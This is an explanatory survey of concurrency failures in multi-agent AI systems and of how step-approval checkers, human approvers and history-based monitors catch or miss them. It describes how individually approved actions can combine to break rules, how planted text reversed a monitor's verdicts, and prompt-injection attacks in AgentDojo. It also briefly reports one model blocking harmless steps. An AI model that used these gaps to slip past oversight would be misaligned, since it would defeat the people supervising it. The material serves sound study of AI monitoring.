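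However, a stale read does not by itself make a history unserializable. The trip ends up in the same state as if the agent had booked the flight before the user changed the date. The booking is wrong in that serial order too, because changing the date without checking existing bookings can break the rule that bookings must match the trip date. To prevent the mismatch, the system must either check the bookings when the date changes or forbid stale reads altogether. Forbidding stale reads is stricter than serializability requires. Write skew involves more than one outdated value, because each agent's decision depends on something the other agent changes.

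### Isolation levels and styles of step approval

Isolation levels differ in which of these anomalies they allow. The table below follows Berenson and colleagues and includes two further anomalies. A dirty read returns a value that another transaction has written but not committed. In a read skew, one transaction reads x, another changes x and y and commits, and the first then reads the new y. The first transaction now has an old x and a new y, which never existed at the same time. The last column gives a style of step approval that behaves similarly.

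| Isolation level | Dirty read | Lost update | Read skew | Phantom | Write skew | Similar style of step approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The checker reads live state, including another agent's half-finished changes |
| Read committed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The checker reads live state at each step and sees only finished changes, but the state may change before the action runs |
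| Repeatable read | No | No | No | Yes | No | Nobody may change an item that an agent has read until that agent's task ends |
| Snapshot isolation | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | The checker relies on a copy from the start of the task and refuses changes to items that somebody else has since changed |
| Serializable | No | No | No | No | No | Each agent reads, gets approval and acts before the next one starts |

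Neither of the two levels just below serializable is stronger than the other. Repeatable read protects the backups, because agent 2 may not delete y while agent 1 still depends on it, but it lets both one-hour tasks through. Snapshot isolation lets both failures through, although it prevents a transaction from getting different results when it repeats a search. (Database products use these names inconsistently. The table uses the definitions based on locks for repeatable read.)

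A checker that reads live state at each step is therefore better than one that uses outdated information, but it is still only in the second row. Looking up both backups right before each approval doesn't help if both approvals come before either deletion.

The last column is only an analogy. An isolation level is a guarantee that the database enforces on every transaction, and it can abort a transaction and undo its writes. A checker can refuse the next step, but earlier steps remain in effect, and some can't be undone. Khan also points out that database theory assumes a lock or snapshot covers the items a transaction reads for as long as it runs. An agent usually has neither while the model generates its next action.

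An agent's context is only loosely comparable to a snapshot. A snapshot shows every item as of one moment, but an agent may have read one file ten minutes ago and another just now, which allows read skew. A checker that relies on this context also usually has no list of what other agents have written since. Its approvals are therefore weaker than snapshot isolation, because they allow lost updates as well as write skew.

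Some real checkers don't fit any row exactly. Anthropic's classifier, which works without tool results, generally has no copy of the state, old or new. Checkers for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of servers, often have one. Gatekeeper is one such checker. Its documentation, *Replicating Data*, explains that a rule requiring a label to be unique can't be tested from the request alone, because the checker also needs the other objects in the cluster. Gatekeeper therefore keeps copies of them.

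Open Policy Agent's *Overview & Architecture* describes a similar copy as "eventually consistent", meaning it catches up with the real state after a delay. Two requests that claim the same label within that delay could both pass. Each check would be correct for the copy, but together the requests would break the rule in the cluster.

### The dependency graph

Comparing a history with every serial order works for two agents but soon becomes impractical, since ten agents have more than three million possible orders. The dependency graph lets us test a history without trying every order.

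Two actions conflict if different transactions perform them on the same item and at least one of them is a write. The graph has a node for every committed transaction and an arrow from T1 to T2 whenever an action of T1 comes before a conflicting action of T2. The arrow means that T1 must come before T2 in any equivalent serial order. There are three kinds of arrow:

- In a write-read dependency, T2 reads a value that T1 wrote.
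- In a write-write dependency, T2 overwrites a value that T1 wrote.
- In a read-write dependency, T2 overwrites a value that T1 read.

The read-write kind is also called an antidependency. T1 has to come first only because T2 overwrites the value T1 read, and no data passes from T1 to T2. With snapshots, this kind of arrow can appear even if T1 reads after T2 has written, since T1 still gets the older version.

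The graph for the backups has two arrows, both antidependencies:

```
            agent 1 read y; agent 2 deleted y
          ------------------------------------>
 Agent 1                                         Agent 2
          <------------------------------------
            agent 2 read x; agent 1 deleted x
```

The upper arrow requires agent 1 to come first and the lower one requires agent 2 to, so no serial order satisfies both. *What write skew looks like* (Jaffray, 2022) explains that a history is serializable exactly when its graph has no cycle. If there is no cycle, any order that follows the arrows is an equivalent serial order.

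This test matters for step approval because serializability makes separate checking sufficient. If each transaction keeps the invariant when it runs alone, then running them one at a time keeps it too, and so does any history with the same effect. Jaffray describes this as a difference between local and global reasoning. Verifying each transaction by itself is enough under serializability, but at any weaker level somebody also has to consider how all the transactions interact.

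Under snapshot isolation, antidependencies are the only arrows that can connect concurrent transactions. A write-read arrow would require one transaction to read what the other had written, but each transaction's snapshot excludes the other's writes. A write-write arrow would require both to write the same item, but then one of them aborts.

Fekete and colleagues use this fact to prove that every cycle under snapshot isolation contains two antidependencies in a row, each between concurrent transactions. Take any cycle, and let T3 be the transaction in it that commits first. Let T2 be the one with an arrow to T3, and T1 the one with an arrow to T2. (T1 and T3 may be the same transaction, as with the backups.)

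1. T2 can't finish before T3 starts, because it would then commit earlier than T3.
2. T3 can't finish before T2 starts, because an arrow from T2 to T3 requires T2 to start before T3 commits.
3. T2 and T3 are therefore concurrent, so the arrow between them is an antidependency.
4. T1 can't finish before T2 starts, because T2 starts before T3 commits, and T1 would again commit earlier than T3. Nor can T2 finish before T1 starts, for the same reason as in step 2. The arrow from T1 to T2 is therefore an antidependency as well.

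The PostgreSQL wiki calls these two adjacent arrows a "dangerous structure". PostgreSQL monitors for this structure to make snapshot isolation serializable. A later section covers whether approvals for agents could work similarly.

A cycle can also include a transaction that writes nothing. In an example from Fekete and colleagues, a customer has a checking account x and a savings account y, both at 0. T1 deposits 20 in savings. T2 withdraws 10 from checking and, because its snapshot doesn't include the deposit, adds an overdraft charge of 1. T3 only prints the balances. It runs after T1 commits but before T2 does, so it prints x = 0 and y = 20.

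The final balances, x = −11 and y = 20, make sense if the withdrawal came before the deposit, but the printout is possible only if the deposit came first. Without T3 the history is serializable, but adding T3 creates a cycle through all three transactions. A supervisor agent that only reads can therefore read values that don't fit any serial order, even if the agents it supervises have done nothing wrong.

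Fekete and colleagues thought such anomalies might be rare in real applications. They showed that TPC-C, a standard benchmark of five transaction programs, never produces a cycle under snapshot isolation. They could do this because they had all five programs in advance and could work out which ones might conflict. Nobody has a comparable list of programs for agents that decide what to read and write during the run, so the TPC-C result gives little reassurance about them.

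### The same pattern in code

In software development, agents often edit the same program in parallel. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) describes a refactoring agent, which reorganizes existing code, and a debugging agent. The refactoring agent finds no references to an attribute called `providing_args` and removes its definition. At the same time, the debugging agent finds the definition and adds a reference to it. Together, the two edits break the rule against dangling references, because the new reference points to a definition that no longer exists.

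Let d be the definition, P the search for references, and u the new reference:

`r1[P] r2[d] w1[d] w2[insert u to P] c1 c2`

Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided the problem. If the refactoring agent had gone first, the debugging agent would have found no definition to refer to. If the debugging agent had gone first, the refactoring agent would have found the new reference and kept the definition.

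This history again has two antidependencies. The debugging agent read the definition that the refactoring agent removed, and the refactoring agent's search missed the reference that the debugging agent added. The history combines the two earlier examples, since the first conflict is over an existing item and the second is over a new one.

The agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a textual conflict. The merge tool compares what each agent wrote, much as a database does under first-committer-wins. A reviewer who sees either change alone would also have good reason to approve it, because removing an unused definition is normal cleanup and the new reference works in the debugging agent's copy of the program.

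Mraz and colleagues also describe a larger refactoring of Django, a framework for building websites, that removes the same attribute. One agent removes it from the central definition, then three others update the code and tests in different parts of the program. The plan relies on these three writing to separate files, but two of them edit the same test file, and one overwrites the other's changes. This lost update is hard to notice because the tests still pass, although some no longer test what their author intended.

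Another failure in the same project has a different cause. One of the three agents writes code that uses the removed attribute in a rarely used debugging path, and the error is discovered only when the final tests fail. That agent started after the central definition had changed, so running the two tasks one at a time would not have prevented the failure. Serializability protects an invariant only if each task preserves it when run alone, and here the tasks left a broken reference even in the right order.

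## Does this happen in running agent systems?

This does happen, at least when several agents read and change the same data. Researchers have recorded an unserializable run on a working server cluster and have reproduced lost updates in released agent software. However, they chose or built most of these cases to show the problem, so the cases are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do.

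### A bad image on a Kubernetes cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded the clearest example on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong image, the packaged copy of a program that a server runs. One agent, working on a repair task from Microsoft's AIOpsLab benchmark, had to find every affected service and restore the right image. A second agent had instructions to look up the current image of one of the three services, geo, and create a canary with the same image. A canary is a separate copy of a service that takes a small share of customers' traffic, so that engineers can try a change on a few people first.

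The run went as follows:

1. The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the wrong image, including geo.
2. The release agent reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one.
3. The release agent creates the canary with that image. The repair agent's list is older than the canary and doesn't include it.
4. The repair agent restores the right image on its three services.
5. Both agents report success.

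Geo now has the right image, but its canary has the wrong one. Because the canary had no running copies yet, no alarm would go off until the next release sent customers to it.

Neither serial order gives this result. If the repair agent goes first, the release agent copies the repaired image. If the release agent goes first, the repair agent finds the canary as a fourth service to fix. Let P be the repair agent's search, g the image of geo, and k the canary. Leaving out the other two repairs, the history is:

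`r1[P] r2[g=bad] w2[insert k to P] w1[g=good] c1 c2`

This case contains the same pair of antidependencies as the refactoring example. The release agent read an image that the repair agent then replaced, and the repair agent's search missed a canary because the release agent added it afterward. Some agent systems try to avoid conflicts by giving each agent its own files to change. That would not have helped here, because the repair agent changed only existing services and the release agent only created a new one.

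No checker reviewed these steps, but we can infer what one would have found. The canary's image matched geo's when the release agent created it, so that step obeyed the rule that the two must match. Repairing geo then broke the rule. A checker with a complete and current view could have refused the repair, but geo would then have kept the bad image. The checker would also have refused the repair in the harmless order, with the release agent first, because the repair agent has to change the two images one at a time and they differ in between. The bank transfer had the same problem.

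Lyu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that "no stronger model would act differently". Their reason is that every read returned the current value and the reason for every write still held when the agent issued it. But the repair agent listed the services again before it finished, and this time it saw the canary and decided it was outside the incident it had to fix. A more suspicious agent might have checked the canary's image.

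### Ten workloads chosen for conflict

The canary run is one of ten workloads in the same study. Five tasks came from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records. Tasks in these benchmarks never compete for the same object, so Lyu and colleagues paired each one with a new task written to produce a textbook anomaly. They ran each pair ten times without coordination, using an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash. A trial passed if its outcome matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

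Only 13% of the uncoordinated trials passed. The same model did best when the two agents ran one after the other, so the tasks themselves were not too hard for it. (With the researchers' own protocol, which a later section covers, correctness came within 5% of the serial runs.)

The 13% suggests that once two tasks conflict, agents seldom avoid the damage by luck or good sense. It doesn't estimate how often agents conflict in normal work, because the researchers chose pairs of tasks that conflict. The uncoordinated runs were about one and a half times as fast as the serial ones, so an owner who measured only speed would prefer them.

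### Khan's measurements of stale reads

Khan measured stale-generation, the failure in which an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. The pilot covered 300 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, divided equally among three workloads. A software layer logged what each agent read, when it read it, and what it later wrote. A detector then searched the log for stale reads. Khan used a program verifier to prove that the detector reports exactly the cases that fit the definition of stale-generation.

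| Workload | What the agents do | Sessions with a stale read |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-execute | A planner writes a plan, then an executor reads it and writes a result | 1% |
| Triage | A reporter writes a ticket, a triager reads it and sets a priority, and an engineer reads both and writes a resolution | 35% |
| Edit-review | An editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes | 100% |

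Khan warns that the workload design produced the two extreme rates. In edit-review, both agents had to read the document before either could write, so a stale read was certain. Plan-execute ran in strict sequence to suppress stale reads, and its single case was probably an agent rereading something out of turn. Only the triage rate was free to vary, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 44%. Khan offers the three rates as a test of the detector, not as an estimate of how common the failure is.

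Many of the stale reads also made no difference. To find out which ones mattered, Khan gave agents the same context again with the fresh value in place of the stale one. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33. The editor's never changed in 100 cases, because it wrote its text without relying on what it had read. So of the 143 stale reads in edit-review, only 43 affected a decision. (A language model judged whether two free-text decisions differed, and it agreed with a human on 59 of 60 cases.)

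Khan also looked at workloads that were not designed to cause stale reads. Six were modeled on example programs for LangGraph and AutoGen, two popular frameworks for building agents, and each ran 100 times. Stale reads occurred in 90 sessions of the one program in which agents shared a workspace, and in none of the other 500 sessions. Khan accepts that this contrast follows largely from the definition, since agents that share no changeable data can't have stale reads. Still, stale reads were frequent in the program with the shared workspace, which follows a common published pattern.

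The other sample was a public collection of recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, compiled for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Khan's detector found no stale-generation in the 600 runs Khan could convert to the right format. The other 642 runs have not been examined, and few of the 600 had agents that read shared data and later changed it. The rate therefore seems to depend mostly on how a system is built. It is near zero when agents only exchange messages or keep separate data, and can be very high when they edit a shared workspace.

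### Lost updates in released software

Khan also traced a bug in deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance. Users could see a to-do list while the agent worked, but the list disappeared when the run finished. The application runs on LangGraph, which keeps shared data in named slots and by default replaces a slot's old value with the new one. A later component sent an update with an empty to-do field, which erased the list without any error. Khan reproduced this on an unmodified copy of LangGraph, where two to-do items vanished under the default rule but survived when a merge function combined the new value with the old one. Adding that function to deer-flow caused a different error, because another component had declared the same slot with an incompatible type.

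This bug is weaker evidence than the canary run. The component that erased the list ran after the one that filled it, so running them one at a time would also have erased it. Khan classifies the bug as a lost update but does not claim that it fits the definition of stale-generation.

Khan's test of Letta, a system in which several agents can share a block of memory, fits the theory better. In each of six rounds, four agents had to read a shared plan and add a step to it at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error, as we would expect if only the last write in each round survived. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises giving each agent a separate section. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in the software that serves language models, includes a similar case. When requests that share a stored conversation overlap, one can silently overwrite another's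 turn. *FailureAtlas* reproduced this with 100 simultaneous requests.

LangGraph does catch one kind of conflict, stopping with an error if two components write to the same slot in the same round. Khan found mentions of this error in 34 code repositories outside the LangGraph project, so developers run into it, but the count doesn't measure how often. Some of these errors may be false alarms, since one bug report describes the error appearing when the components wrote to different slots.

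Even a single agent's steps can take effect in the wrong order. Khan gave models a task with five tools to use in sequence: create a database, migrate its structure, load data, build a search index, and switch on live traffic. GPT-4o-mini often requested all five in one turn, in the right order. LangGraph's standard tool runner starts such calls together, so they take effect in whatever order they finish. In all 18 turns that requested all five tools, the steps took effect in the wrong order, and traffic could go to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by requesting one call at a time.

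This test simulated the tools' delays and effects, so its rates don't carry over to real deployments, but the consequence for step approval is more general. LangGraph lists results in the order of the requests, so the transcript looks correct. A checker that approved the five calls in that order would have approved a different sequence from the one that ran.

### Are "coordination failures" really concurrency failures?

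Some researchers think this kind of failure is already common under other names. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that many failures people attribute to poor communication or coordination between agents are concurrency failures. Their claim covers systems in which agents read or change shared data, including messages, while other agents are reasoning. In one of their examples, agent A sends out a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts work on the original plan before the correction arrives. C has acted on a stale read, meaning out-of-date information, though an observer might blame bad communication. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, reached a similar diagnosis after ten years of research on coordination in distributed systems.

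The examples are convincing, but the percentages in the ICML paper are less so. These percentages come from the study by Cemri and colleagues and from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper that shares three authors with the ICML paper.

| Figure | Use in the ICML paper | What the original study counted |
|---|---|---|
| 41% to 86.7% | Failure rates of multi-agent systems | Failed tasks of every kind (Cemri and colleagues) |
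| 36.9% | Misalignment between agents, caused by stale reads and inconsistent state | A share of recorded failures in an early version of the study, later revised to 32.3% (Cemri and colleagues) |
| 37.2% | Agents submit too early because nothing makes them wait | A share of all analyzed runs, about half of which succeeded (Liu and colleagues) |
| 29.9% | Agents can't agree because of conflicting concurrent states | A share of the same runs (Liu and colleagues) |

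Yang and colleagues also add the last two figures and report that the two problems account for 67.1% of failures. But both figures are shares of all runs, not just failed ones, and the sum counts 67 runs twice because they had both problems. The correct total is 135 of about 301 runs, or 45%. The share of failed runs could still be higher than 67%, so these figures don't show whether the claim is too strong.

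More importantly, these may not have been concurrency failures at all. In Silo-Bench, each agent holds one part of a set of data, and the agents must exchange information to compute an answer, such as the largest number in the set. They work in rounds, and a message sent in one round arrives at the start of the next. The data itself doesn't change while the agents work. One agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, which looks more like poor judgment than a stale read. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to weak reasoning about the information the agents had gathered. But they also recommend formal synchronization points, which they saw in successful runs, so forcing agents to wait might still help.

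The figure for misalignment has a similar problem, because Cemri and colleagues sort failures into 14 types, none of which is a concurrency fault. Khan points out that their method may have been unable to detect such faults, in which case the figure can't show how many there were. Lyu and colleagues rely on the same early figure when they describe these failures as already documented at scale.

An experiment that Yang and colleagues cite gives better support, because it varied the isolation between agents and measured the effect. In tests of CAID, a system for coding agents, teams scored 63.3% when each agent worked in its own copy of the project and the system checked the changes at the merge. Teams that shared one workspace scored 55.5%, about eight percentage points lower and slightly worse than a single agent at 57.2%.

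Yang and colleagues argue that a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. The main rival view is that better models will resolve conflicts by themselves. As an example of how the risk grows, if each pair of agents independently has a 1% chance of a conflict, the chance of at least one conflict among 10 agents (45 pairs) is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36%. With 30 agents (435 pairs), it is about 99%.

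The calculation holds only if the 1% stays fixed, and a better model might lower it by dividing the work well or rereading data before acting. A conflict also does no harm if the agents notice and repair it. Apart from the calculation, Yang and colleagues argue that agents use expensive computation when they negotiate in ordinary language, that nobody can audit a habit of coordination that exists only in a model's weights, and that models have seen little training data on refused locks or aborted work.

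Missing information seems to be a more basic obstacle than weak reasoning. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) cites evidence that leading models reliably find concurrency bugs in small programs when given the whole program. The paper's own agent had to investigate a system of about 406,000 lines, and its wrong explanations were consistent with everything it had seen. Only the running system held a record of the order of events. A stronger model would also have lacked that record, unless it knew to look for it and had access to it.

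A second ICML paper, "Position: Stop Hardcoding Multi-Agent Workflows That General Agents Will Outgrow", warns that coordination logic written for today's models will become a burden as models improve. It mainly criticizes fixed roles, fixed message routing and fixed divisions of work, which depend on what a model can do. A mechanism that tells an agent its data has changed depends much less on the model's abilities, so both papers could be right.

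### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures how often agents break system-wide rules in ordinary use, and Khan says the rate in production is not established. The available incident data covers other problems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a catalog of 63 production incidents, categorized as budget overruns, runaway loops and endless retries.

Ordinary benchmarks can't show how often write skew happens either, because they report only how many tasks succeed. Yang and colleagues point out that a system that completes 70% of its tasks could be losing another 20% to stale reads without anyone noticing. To identify write skew, an investigator has to know what each agent read as well as what it wrote, and reads are easy to miss. Lyu and colleagues cite one attempt to reconstruct agents' reads from network traffic, in which 74% of the reads on a coding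 workload were invisible.

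## Would a better approver, or one who sees the whole history, fix it?

A better approver would fix only part of the problem, because approvals can go wrong in two ways. In a judgment error, the approver allows a step that it should have refused given the state of the system at that moment, such as deleting the only backup. In a composition error, every approval is correct when the approver gives it, but the approved steps together break a rule. An approver with better judgment makes fewer judgment errors. Seeing a longer history prevents some composition errors, but only if the history contains the relevant facts.

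### How judgment errors add up

Even a small error rate matters over a long run. Let p be the probability that a step is harmful and the checker approves it anyway. Suppose p is the same for every step and the mistakes are independent. Then n steps pass without a judgment error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a share d of all steps is dangerous and the checker misses a share m of those, then p = dm, which is much smaller than m because most steps are harmless. In a test by Anthropic, described below, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the auto mode classifier missed 11%. If one step in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure), the chance of at least one dangerous step getting through over 1,000 steps would be 58% with people and 10% with the classifier.

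The independence assumption is doubtful. People in the test refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so p rises over time. This barely changes the example, because people missed most of the commands even at the start. The chance is 56% at the early rate and 61% at the late one. Mistakes can also cluster. An agent that has misunderstood its task may propose the same dangerous command ten times, and a checker that missed it once will probably miss it again. For the same average p, clustering makes a run without errors more likely than the formula predicts, but runs with errors tend to have more of them.

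If p = 0, the formula gives zero for any number of steps. But the two agents in the earlier example would still lose both backups, because both approvals were correct when the checker gave them and neither counts toward p.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably routine and a careful person would approve them too, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A test run by a research vendor is better evidence. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%).

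In 800 cases only the classifier stopped the command, and in 6 cases only the person did. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding a person as a second check behind it would have helped very little. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product. Still, the gap is so large that neither fact is likely to explain all of it. The test did not measure composition errors, because each planted command was dangerous by itself.

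The classifier improved partly because it had better information. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An apparent improvement in judgment can therefore come from a better view of the state, which the first premise of the proof that step approval works concerned.

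Developers also say they review some actions less closely than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Of these users, 64% said they often do so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

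Developers who review code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were *more* likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't), but the survey can't show whether that knowledge caused the difference. The answers are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers in general, so the percentages are rough.

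In the same survey, only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing their agents' actions, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. A person who approves single commands all day has little chance to notice composition errors, such as two commands that don't fit together.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this will get worse, because long use of automated systems weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots, so it supports the claim only indirectly. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. Their remedies include breaks,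 rotating staff between tasks, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic's test did.

Most of these remedies would lower p. Batch review, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, could do more. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the person all the changes, so that the person can judge related changes together. People seem to engage more with larger units. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those who rejected plans may have just preferred a different approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once chains of actions grow long. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action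 is, with batch review as one of the options. But a batch from one agent leaves out what other agents have changed, and if the changes took effect on a live system as the agent worked, the review comes too late to prevent a violation.

### What more context adds

Pandey and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict depends on how much it can see. They used the scheduling assistant described earlier, whose choice of free slot can reveal a confidential interview. Nine language models judged the assistant's actions one at a time, in ten versions of the scenario run three times each. Eight never blocked a step in these trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of 30 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 harmless trials, so this was probably general caution. All nine blocked an openly forbidden step, forwarding information to an outsider, in every trial that tested it.

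Pandey and colleagues then showed the same models both runs side by side. Eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. The models hadn't changed, so the extra information made the difference. However, the results table doesn't report false alarms on harmless pairs, so we can't tell how well the models distinguish a leak from an innocent choice between two free slots. The extra information came from a second run, so even a perfect log of the first would not have contained it.

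In another experiment, the history of a single run was enough to prevent failures. An agent based on the model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. Each disclosure was permitted on its own, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. The failure rate therefore depends on the model, but a running total prevents these failures with any model.

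Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, tried to predict violations. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated office and programming tasks. After each step, their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be reversed. Fixed rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

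The monitor treats the levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next level depends only on the current one. In the training runs, an agent at "mild" stayed there on the next step with probability 0.74, moved to "elevated" with 0.13 and went straight to "violated" with 0.13. From "elevated", the probability of a violation on the next step was 0.07. The chance of going from "mild" to a violation within two steps is therefore about

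0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor uses a separate chain for each category of task and intervenes when the predicted probability passes a threshold. The test covered 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation:

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| A model that judges one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
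| The same model, also shown the three most recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

Showing the model a little history produced two more detections and three more false alarms, so the added context did not make it better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. SafetyDrift's score is much higher, but it is weak evidence that tracking an agent's history helps, because the type of task alone predicted violations very well. All 100 runs on communication tasks and 80 of the 100 on data handling ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 on system administration and debugging. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the first step would have done about as well as SafetyDrift, catching 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raising false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

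The definition of a violation also favors SafetyDrift over the models. The labels depend mostly on which tools the agent used and which files it read. An agent that read customer records and then emailed a summary with all the private details removed could still be labeled a violator. A model that recognized the email as harmless would then be marked wrong.

### Rules and learned guards

The two main ways a guard can use an agent's history are to apply written rules to it and to learn from examples what a dangerous sequence looks like.

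FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built, applies rules. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language from database research. The following one blocks an action `a` if it sends something outside the organization, depends on untrusted material and also depends on a secret:

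`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The labels `Tainted` and `HasSecret` spread along the arrows. If an agent reads a secret and sends a message based on it to a second agent, the second agent's later actions are also labeled `HasSecret`. This prevents a helper agent from escaping the label, as it could escape the one-bit record described earlier. Within one agent, however, the labels are almost as imprecise as that record. A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so FORGE assumes it depends on everything there.

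FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads to turn it against its user. The share of successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Enforcing rules doesn't always reduce useful work, since FORGE raised the success rate on airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark from 74.7% to 81.5%.

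In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for some type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. They checked the rules against recorded runs, without running any agents. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attack sequences in the STAC collection and 70.1% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, far too many for automatic blocking.

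This result was largely due to the recordings. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so a rule that requires one flags every risky action, regardless of what happened earlier. A rule that used information the recordings did contain worked better. It flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms on the banking tasks fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

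That rule introduced a new weakness. A longer history helps only to the extent that its contents are trustworthy, and an attacker can sometimes write into the history that the monitor trusts. Planted text that made the recipient look familiar reversed the verdict in 94% of the flagged banking runs. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting a recipient only if it came from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself had made, which did not reduce detection or add false alarms.

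Written rules also can't account for what a text means. On R-Judge, a set of recorded agent runs where much of the harm lies in message content, the five rules caught only 23.6% of the unsafe runs. Learned guards do much better on that benchmark, but their scores elsewhere are modest. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had models judge 1,000 finished trajectories, about half of them unsafe. In some trajectories, a risk that enters early does damage only several turns later. The best F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe runs detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 76.7%, for GPT-5.4. AgentDoG, a model trained to guard agents, scored 71.1%, and LlamaGuard4, a more general guard, scored 41.7%.

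Calling every trajectory unsafe would give an F1 of 66%, and even GPT-5.4 beat that by only about ten points. It detected 87% of the unsafe trajectories, but its figures imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. It identified the type of failure in only 13.5% of the unsafe trajectories. Li and colleagues gave the models complete trajectories, so the scores don't show how well a guard would do partway through a run, when it has to decide whether to approve an action.

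*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that judges each proposed action before it runs, using the user's request and the history so far. The model's training data includes pairs of trajectories that begin the same way but continue with a safe action in one and an unsafe action in the other. This teaches it to judge an action by its context rather than by the tool's name. Its average F1 on two sets of individual steps was 84.1%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 83.3%.

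On ATBench, StepGuard scored 71.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 69.8%, seven points below GPT-5.4's score in the original study. The test setup can therefore matter more than the choice between these two guards. In live runs on AgentDojo with StepGuard, 1.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90.7% of its ordinary tasks. The StepGuard and FORGE studies used different agents and prompts, so although this result looks better than FORGE's, it doesn't settle which approach is better. StepGuard was less convincing on AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful things directly. It cut the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

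Rules and learned guards fail in different ways, and a system can combine them. A rule can keep an exact total or trace where a recipient's details came from, and it gives the same result every time. A learned guard can recognize that a message contains something private even if nobody wrote a rule for it. FORGE lets a policy call a classifier to make such judgments, but the guarantee then depends on the classifier being right.

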